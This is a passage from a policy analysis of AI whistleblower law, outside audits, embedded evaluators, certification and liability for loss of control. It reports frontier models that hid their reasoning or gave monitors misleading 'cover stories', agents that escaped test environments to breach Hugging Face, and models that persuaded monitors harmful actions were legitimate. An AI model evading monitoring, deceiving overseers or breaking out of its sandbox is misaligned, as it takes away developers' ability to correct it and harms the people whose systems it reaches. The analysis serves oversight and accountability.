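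### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The March 2026 amendment removed these protections entirely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The loss may be smaller than it looks. Most states' general whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, but New York's also protects other reports, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

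Illinois's act closely follows California's, but its whistleblower rules take effect a year before its framework duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. During 2027, employees will therefore be able to report a danger or an unreported incident, but not a breach of the framework duties, which won't have taken effect. The act also creates no private right of action, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If courts apply that to retaliation, a dismissed employee could not sue under the act and would depend on the state's Attorney General.

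Grassley's federal bill would protect more people and cover more kinds of warning. It covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum death toll or dollar loss. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this test for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The bill would also cover violations of federal law and security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would override non-disclosure and arbitration agreements.

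Accounts differ on whether the original bill covers contractors. Bloomberg Government reports that it does, while Sayidali and colleagues describe contractors as an addition in a later version. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, when the original was still in committee. Congress had enacted neither by mid-September, when the coalition wrote to the Senate.

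### An engineer sees a model evade monitoring

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer notices that a model on an internal project has been sending some of its work through a process the company's monitoring software does not record. Nobody has been harmed, and the company has not clearly broken a law.

The engineer could report a danger. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe, but it is harder to show that the potential harm is large enough. The engineer needs reasonable grounds to think that the company's use of the model could contribute to harm above the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk. That is easier to argue about a model that controls much of the company's computing than about one that sorts bug reports. A reasonable belief can qualify even if it is wrong, but the engineer must decide whether to speak before knowing whether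 a court would find it reasonable.

The engineer could instead report a violation. The evasion itself does not violate the act, which regulates what companies do, but it might be a critical safety incident, which the company would have to report. If managers learned of the evasion and stayed silent, the engineer might reasonably believe that they had broken the act. This depends on whether the model used deception in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the same test that made the Hugging Face breach so hard to classify.

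The engineer may have a stronger case under the company's own safety framework. If the company has promised to suspend any model that evades monitoring, and managers keep this one running, they have broken the act. If the framework is vague, the engineer would have much less to report.

The outcome also depends on the engineer's job and choice of listener:

| What happens | Position under Californian law |
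|---|---|
| A safety tester tells a manager, with good reason to fear a catastrophe | Protected |
| A safety tester tells the Attorney General that the company is ignoring its framework | Protected |
| A safety tester finds the evasion worrying but cannot link it to a catastrophe or a breach | Doubtful |
| A product engineer tells the Attorney General about a breach | General whistleblower law only |
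| A product engineer warns of a danger, with no breach | Doubtful, because general law protects reports of violations |
| A contractor reports either one | Doubtful, because SB 53 refers to employees |
| A safety tester tells a journalist | No protection under SB 53 |

Grassley's bill would help the product engineer most, because it would not limit protection to safety staff. The safety tester with a vague worry might still have trouble qualifying for protection, since one harmless evasion may not be a "substantial and specific" danger.

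Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. Under SB 53, a member of the safety staff would have needed reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe, and the breach fell far short of the act's threshold.

### Whether anyone is there to notice

Legal protection doesn't help if nobody notices the problem, and some models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, including company employees. The sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading "cover story". Staff noticed these cases and could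 report them, but nobody knows how many they missed.

Employees must also understand what they have seen. An engineer with one piece of the evidence may think it is a minor bug, and SB 53's special protection would not cover a report of one.

A company can limit the number of witnesses by keeping a project secret. If only five people know about it, managers may easily guess who made an anonymous report. SB 53 also does not clearly protect outside workers. Anthropic's accidental intrusions into real companies, for example, followed a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, whose staff might have been well placed to spot the open internet connection.

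Automated research will probably leave even fewer witnesses. As AI systems write and review more of a company's code, work that once left ten engineers who knew something about what happened might leave one engineer with a summary written by an AI system. Stronger whistleblower laws can't replace the knowledge the other nine would have had, but automatic logs and outside evaluators working inside the company might provide some of it.

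### What changed when staff spoke out

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about their right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

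Legislators later took up both complaints. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and protects some warnings even when nobody has broken a law. Grassley also cited restrictive agreements as a reason for his bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

A dispute at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how hard retaliation is to prove. The company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. It said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof was meant for such disputes, but concerns about child safety probably would not count as concerns about a catastrophic risk. The same limit would have excluded Suchir Balaji,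 a former OpenAI employee who spoke out in 2024 about the company's use of copyrighted material.

The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His post on X, which said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Mills. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead companies to do later.

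In October, Coxon told the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). SB 53 would have done little for him, because he took his warning to the public and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the act. He influenced the political argument. A week after his resignation became news, the coalition that included ARI wrote a letter citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's incidents as grounds for binding standards. But ARI had been asking for stronger rules long before, so the letter is weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

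Kokotajlo, Coxon and the letter's signatories drew attention to silencing agreements and dangers they expected, but none is known to have exposed a specific loss of control that a company was hiding. Employees may have reported one privately, but the public might not know because SB 53 exempts their reports to the state from public records requests.

### Whether protection deters concealment

Whistleblower protection may also work when nobody uses it. A manager who thinks of leaving an incident out of a report to the state has to consider that any engineer who knows about it could report it. Directors who receive the internal reports each quarter can't easily claim later that nobody told them. Both give a company good reason to deal with a problem before an employee takes it to the Attorney General.

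This deterrent effect will be hard to measure. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports. A low total could mean that companies had little to hide or that their staff were afraid to speak. Deterrence could also backfire if managers responded by telling fewer people about sensitive projects. And it can only influence managers who know that something is wrong, so it would not help if a model had deceived everyone at the company.

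## Misaligned systems and what private audits can verify

If a misaligned model has deceived everyone at the company that built it, an outside auditor may be the next person with a chance to notice. That chance depends largely on what the auditor is asked to check, which could be whether the company followed its safety framework, whether the framework is good enough, or whether the model is aligned. People who call for audits often don't specify which they mean, and a certificate may show only that the company followed its own framework.

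### Compliance, adequacy and alignment

Suppose a museum asks an outside firm to check its night security. The firm can confirm from the logbook and cameras that the guards made their rounds. Judging whether hourly rounds would stop a competent thief takes more expertise. Telling whether one of the guards is a thief is harder still, because a dishonest guard would behave well during the inspection.

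An auditor can check compliance with a safety framework mostly from records. If a developer has promised to run certain tests before staff use a new model, the auditor can look up when the tests ran, who read the results and when staff got access. This is difficult when the promises are vague. In early 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model since SB 53's transparency duties took effect, and within a day The Midas Project, an AI safety organisation, accused the company of breaking the law. Dean Ball took no side in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, but he pointed out that OpenAI now had a legal duty to follow its policies and that no trusted institution existed to settle what the ambiguous parts meant.

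To decide whether a plan is adequate, an auditor has to judge whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability, whether the safeguards would hold, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. No agreed standard exists for these judgments, though an expert can still find plain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have had no reason to raise these problems.

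Alignment is the hardest of the three to check, because the auditor must infer how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested, including ones where it has far more power than it has now. An aligned model would probably score well on tests, but so would a misaligned model that can tell when people are testing it, so running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. An auditor can also examine how the company trained the model, read records of its behaviour in real work and study its internal workings, but none of these methods is mature enough to show whether a model is aligned.

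### Ball's argument from financial auditing

Ball's case for private audits starts with company accounts. In February 2026 he wrote that if the law made Walmart publish its income but nobody audited companies, Walmart could obey by reporting a number, and the public couldn't tell whether it was true. People mostly trust company accounts because private firms check them against accounting principles, which a private non-profit writes and a federal regulator oversees. With the help of an AI system, Ball roughly estimated that the average audit fee is under 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue.

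Ball thought frontier AI had reached the position of the unaudited Walmart. He proposed that expert private bodies, overseen by federal agencies rather than states, should "first and foremost" verify that companies live up to their public claims, and report their findings both publicly and privately. He thought legislators were probably right to drop the audits proposed in early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the drafts had not settled who the auditors would be, what qualifications they would need or how they would stay financially independent.

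The comparison works well for compliance but is much weaker for adequacy, because a frontier developer writes its own safety framework, whereas Walmart does not write the accounting principles its auditor applies. Financial auditors also know fairly clearly what they are measuring, but nobody has an equivalent definition of an aligned model. Ball accepts part of this. He wrote that AI verification would almost certainly not be auditing in the accounting sense, and he hoped the new bodies would help write technical standards as they worked. He also warned that the industry might capture those bodies, or that verification might become a box-checking exercise.

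Ball went further in his June 2026 essay *What Should Be Done*. According to SmarterX, he argued that the federal government's voluntary testing scheme had become an approval regime in which nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. He wanted the government to regulate companies instead of individual models, with government-certified auditors checking each company against the framework that company had published.

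Miles Brundage had made a similar argument for auditing organisations rather than single models in an interview on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Brundage is a former OpenAI adviser who now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Ball advises.

For loss of control, auditing the company has advantages over certifying individual models. A company changes its internal models constantly, so a certificate for one version may soon describe a model that no longer exists. An audit of the company can also cover the procedures around a model, which no test of the model would reveal. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on these procedures as on the model itself, for example on whether monitoring covers every place the model runs and what staff do when it raises an alarm. In OpenAI's handling of its July outage, one team had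 seen the warning signs but another had not heard about them. An audit of the company might catch this kind of failure, which a test of the model would miss.

Readers objected in the comments on the essay at Hyperdimensional that the proposal is circular, because an auditor would check each company against a plan the company wrote. By one reader's account, Ball conceded this in the essay and answered that frameworks would converge with experience. That may happen, but the same reader asked what leverage the auditor has in the meantime, when a permissive framework suits the company. The reader suggested that auditors look for records of what a company had turned down to its own disadvantage, such as a faster training method that it judged too risky. A company that merely met its own weak standards would have no such records. But a company could stage a few minor sacrifices, and the reader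 admitted that such evidence can be gamed.

Another reader asked what the auditors would inspect. Drug regulators write manufacturing rules and audit factories against them, but AI has no equivalent rules. Until such rules exist, an honest auditor could at least say publicly that a company's framework is too vague to audit. This would embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, but it would not make the framework stricter.

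### METR's review of Anthropic's case

The best evidence on what outside review can establish comes from METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR examined whether Anthropic's argument was good enough, which goes well beyond checking compliance.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To support this rating, Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do much covertly, that the faults it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also expected little harm from a model that was misaligned only in certain situations. It thought its monitoring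 and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining possibilities.

It is hard to prove that a model has no unnoticed misalignment. Anthropic offered four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, an examination of how it had trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. By its own account, each showed at most that such misalignment was "unlikely", and two showed only that it was "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combined the four to reach its overall verdict of "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four are fairly independent, but a model that was good at hiding its goals could have distorted more than one of them.

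METR's three reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. By comparison, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that reviewed the chemical and biological section of the February report, received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. The METR reviewers reported that they had changed none of their conclusions before publication.

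METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July 2026, according to a detailed Japanese account of the review, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But they thought it was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably detect a higher risk.

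They gave several reasons for this doubt:

- Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert ability to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The reviewers thought it a poor substitute, because it missed methods such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such methods in real incidents.
- Some of the later incidents looked like the severe, situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely. This weakened its whole argument that similar cases would be rare.
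- The internal report contained examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the monitoring had responded, which Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research higher, than the public evidence suggested.

They urged Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld. They also recommended that people try to defeat the monitoring system from end to end, and that Anthropic's list of dangers include AI systems undermining the company's own decisions about safety.

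This is a good result for outside review. Three reviewers working from one document found that an important measurement was a poor proxy and that the public's picture of the monitoring was too favourable. A compliance check would not have found either problem. But the reviewers could not establish that the models were aligned, and did not claim to.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not very capable, so that conclusion has to be revisited each time models improve. The review appeared on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date it assessed. Under a yearly audit like the one Illinois will require, the delay could be much longer.

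More access does not remove these difficulties. METR saw a large amount of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. METR therefore knew more than it had in the October review, but its readers had to take more of the argument on trust.

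### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and use its systems, rather than testing a finished model from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, on rather different terms.

春夏冬 describes the terms on which Anthropic admitted the METR team in October. Six people have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the models' architecture, because evaluators also work with Anthropic's competitors and might leak it by accident. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. METR keeps the team apart from its other employees, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

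Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing. It can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR can then state publicly whether it thought a removal was justified and how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights so far, and those with the lowest level of access need its approval to publish at all.

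OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The comparison below covers two of the OpenAI pilots and METR's arrangement at Anthropic, using the terms given by Transluce and in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

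| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, with listed exceptions | Training, evaluations and internal use, within set rules | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many records of past runs |
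| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove agreed categories of information | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on its work | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |

Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will be able to examine at least one. This restriction matters a great deal for loss of control. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report, but not the public.

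In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the pilots gave assessors very narrow scopes. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. That would discourage an engineer who has noticed something odd and wants to mention it quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

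Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to act, and thought the pilots might well satisfy its voluntary commitments to the White House, though not Altman's own pledge. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported a warning from researchers at Nightingale that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

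Even so, Apollo's pilot comes closer to testing alignment than any of the state laws do. Apollo will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. Records of real work are especially useful because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may misbehave during an ordinary task. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and will be able to read the unedited reasoning that models write before they answer.

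Employee-like access should make it much easier to check compliance, and fairly easy to see where a plan is weak. It helps less with checking alignment, because the employees don't know whether their models are aligned either. Embedded evaluators may bring better tests and have fewer reasons to overlook a bad result, and they might notice something the staff missed. But if they find no sign of misalignment, that doesn't show that the model is safe.

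### Certification schemes

Proposals for licensed independent verification organisations differ in what a certificate would mean.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, goes furthest in assessing whether safety frameworks are adequate. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), licensed bodies would judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. A company could follow its plan perfectly and still fail that review, which answers the complaint about circularity. But somebody would have to decide which bounds are acceptable and how to tell whether a company was within them. For misalignment, a verifier would face the same problem as METR, which accepted Anthropic's conclusion but did not trust the methods to detect a higher risk. A verifier limited to pass or fail could not easily report both judgments.

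California's SB 813, which failed, would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI models. As first introduced in 2025, it offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. A developer might have gained that protection for a secretly misaligned model if a certifier had approved it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such bodies, mentions pilots and study measures "from California to Connecticut". Connecticut's pilot could show whether a state can recruit and supervise competent verifiers, but it would provide little evidence about loss of control unless a frontier developer took part and let the verifiers see its internal models.

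Fathom writes in its article that a few independent groups are making progress, but "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". It sees this as a reason to set up verification organisations now, so that they can build the science. That is a fair argument for funding them and giving them access, but a poor one for attaching legal protection to their certificates before the science exists.

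### Who chooses and pays the certifier

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a certifier that fails too many clients will lose business to a more lenient one, so standards can fall even if nobody is corrupt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the banks' mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a commentary on Ball's proposals, questions the independence of verification organisations on similar grounds.

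Illinois's independence rules deal with the crudest version of this problem, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year. Government licensing would add a check, because an agency could withdraw the licence of a certifier that passed everyone. To use that power, the agency would need to recognise a lax audit, which takes much of the expertise that Ball thinks governments lack.

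The companies and evaluators have tried several ways around the problem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and temporary workspace. Anthropic would prefer evaluators' money to come eventually from a pooled fund or from government. According to 春夏冬, neither exists, so Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work and is discussing with METR and other non-profits whether they could cover some of the cost of embedded work.

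Embedded evaluators face more than financial pressure, because they all depend on the company for access. A group that has spent years building its expertise around frontier models has a lot to lose if a company declines to renew the arrangement. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. That lets outsiders see some of the pressure, but OpenAI still decides which requests to grant.

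Insurance offers another way to choose the auditor. Ball suggested in February that an insurer could require a developer to pass an independent check before covering some of its legal liability. A stronger proposal would legally require frontier developers to carry insurance, so that they could not avoid the check by going uninsured. The insurer would have to pay if the auditor missed something, so it would want an accurate audit rather than a generous one. It could also charge a company more for weak monitoring or for giving internal models broad permissions, without having to prove any model was misaligned.

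Insurance should work best for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems. Insurers have almost no history of claims for anything worse. They also cap what they will pay on a policy. An insurer with a $1 billion cap would lose the same amount in a $500 billion accident as in a $1 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for the extra auditing that might prevent the larger accident. Because insurers compete for customers, one that underestimated the risk of misalignment could offer the lowest premiums for years before anyone found out.

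## Whether liability can deter a loss of control

An insurer can push a developer towards caution only if the developer expects to pay for accidents. Weil and Arnold argued in their comments to California's expert advisers, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that a company has no reason to insure against the harm it causes if it does not expect courts to hold it liable. Such a company would also have little use for a safe harbor, so weak liability will weaken voluntary certification as well as insurance.

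### Negligence and strict liability

Most claims for compensation after a loss of control would come under tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wronged them, even without a contract between them. In the United States, state judges have made most of this law case by case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, explains how tort law already applies to frontier developers.

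Under negligence, a company pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused harm it could have foreseen. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples of strict liability: rubble from a neighbour's dynamite, and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand.

Courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and whether it is common. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, because only a few companies develop it and the risks may be unusually large, but courts are reluctant to add new activities. Courts also tend not to apply strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's control, so it would be hard to use against the developer of a model that anyone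 can download. It suits internal deployment better, because the company still controls the model.

The Lawfare article describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. According to the article, the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence in both. After the events of July 2026, a developer could hardly claim that an escape like the one in the first case was unforeseeable.

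### What a precaution is worth to the company

In theory, the threat of damages makes a company treat other people's losses as its own, so that it pays for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the probability of an accident by Δ*p*, and the accident would do harm worth *H*. Society gains from the precaution if:

*c* < Δ*p* × *H*

The company makes a different comparison. It pays damages only if someone sues successfully, which has probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *W*. The company therefore gains only if:

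*c* < Δ*p* × *q* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*)

A precaution can be worth far more to society than to the company that would pay for it. In a hypothetical case, a precaution cuts the probability of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The company has $300 billion with which to pay damages, and lawsuits succeed half the time. The precaution is worth 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion, to society, but only 0.001 × 0.5 × $300 billion, or $150 million, to the company. If it cost $1 billion, a company that cared only about damages would reject it, even though the benefit to society would be twice the cost.

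The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Case | Worth to society | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2 billion | $150 million |
| Every lawsuit succeeds | $2 billion | $300 million |
| The harm is $1 billion instead of $2 trillion | $1 million | $500,000 |
| The company thinks the precaution cuts the risk by only 0.01 points | $2 billion | $15 million |
| The precaution leaves a 0.1 per cent risk unchanged but limits the harm to $500 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |

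The shortfall for the $1 billion accident comes entirely from lawsuits that fail, so courts could remove it by doubling the damages in those that succeed. Doubling the damages for the $2 trillion catastrophe would achieve nothing, because the original damages would already take everything the company had.

The company's condition fits strict liability better than negligence. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing, so a precaution that a court would have required can save it more. Suppose the precaution cuts the probability of the catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The company also escapes liability for the remaining 0.2 per cent, so its expected liability falls by $450 million, compared with $150 million under strict liability. But a precaution that no court would have required saves the company nothing, and without a settled test for misalignment, many useful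 precautions against it may fall into that group.

Companies also have reasons for caution that would exist without liability. A developer that caused a catastrophe would probably lose its customers and its freedom to operate, and its managers might die in it. These reasons may well matter more than liability in the worst cases.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Such a company has too little reason to take care or buy insurance, and too much reason to carry on with a risky activity, because other people bear part of the loss. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986.

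Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in an essay for Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, he writes, the company has "no further reason to care about additional increases" in the harm.

The last row of the table shows why this is a particular problem for loss of control. Limits on a model's access and practised shutdown procedures may not prevent misbehaviour, but they can contain the damage. They are among the best precautions available when nobody can tell whether a model is misaligned. But if the harm would exceed the company's assets with or without these precautions, liability gives the company no reason to pay for them.

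The problem is worse for a start-up, which may be able to build a dangerous model long before it has $300 billion. A large company could also reduce what it stands to lose by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, much as shipowners often put each tanker in a separate company. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but insurers cap what they will pay.

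### Weil's remedy

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that companies pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals a risk of something much worse, a court would add punitive damages for that risk to the victim's compensation. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

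As a simplified example, suppose a company's models have a 10 per cent chance of causing a contained accident that costs $100 million, and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion. If a court would add $20 billion in punitive damages after the contained accident, the company's expected punitive damages would also be $2 billion. The company could pay a $20 billion award, but not a $2 trillion one. The example assumes that victims of the smaller accident always win in court, and it ignores any damages victims could collect after the catastrophe.

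Punitive damages for small accidents give a company a strong reason to prevent them, but it could do so by training its models to avoid embarrassing mistakes while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this in an online discussion, calling it a potential Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also tend to reduce the larger risk. The formula for damages would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together.

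Even a well-designed formula works only if there are smaller accidents to apply it to. If the contained accident in the example had only a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, the court would have to award $400 billion, which is more than the company has. Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, writing that liability does not deal well with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold a company liable for the harm that follows if its actions push the leading developers to move faster and take less care.

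Measuring the risk may be an even bigger problem. Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, because both make companies pay for harm they impose on others. They consider a direct tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. But Weil's formula requires a court to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The court would know more than a tax official, since it could study how the smaller accident occurred, but its estimate would still be largely a guess. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2030 was more than ten times higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Punitive damages based on those estimates would vary just as much.

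US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. A state legislature could not remove that limit, although courts can take some account of the harm that might have happened.

Besides punitive damages, Weil's framework includes strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. He outlined both in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026). Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, but the amount the developer could pay would not increase.

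### The Hugging Face breach under Weil's test

The July 2026 breach is the kind of accident Weil has in mind. The damage to Hugging Face was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, but the agents' behaviour suggested that more capable ones could do far more harm. Whether the breach would justify punitive damages depends on the cheapest way OpenAI could have prevented it.

One answer is that OpenAI could have fixed the particular software flaws its agents used to reach the internet. Those fixes would have stopped this attack but done little about future models, which may find other flaws. So on this view, Weil's test would support only a small punitive award.

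A better answer is that OpenAI could have acted on the warning signs one of its teams saw in May. Passing on the warning and pausing the tests would have been a small burden. Monitoring agents closely and getting warnings to the right people would also help against a much more capable misaligned model. On this view, the test for damages supports a substantial award, though it would not cover risks that better monitoring could not reduce.

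Punitive damages should be lower for Anthropic's three incidents, even if the victims' losses were similar. The cheapest precaution was to check whether the test environment had an internet connection, which would do much less to stop a model that was trying to escape. However, a court would have to decide which precaution was the most cost-effective, and the two sides' experts would disagree.

The first case to test these questions began on 29 September 2026, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that LASST seeks no damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's computer-crime law by disabling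 safeguards and setting its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. This could make managers more careful about risks they know of, but it might not cover a model whose misbehaviour nobody at the company had noticed. LASST must also show that the breach injured it. It relies on the staff time it diverted to briefing officials and the public, which a court may find too indirect.

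The case could still settle whether developers can avoid liability by blaming their AI agents. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the courts apply the law as written, that defense will fail. But the law does not impose strict liability, so a plaintiff must still prove the other elements of the claim.

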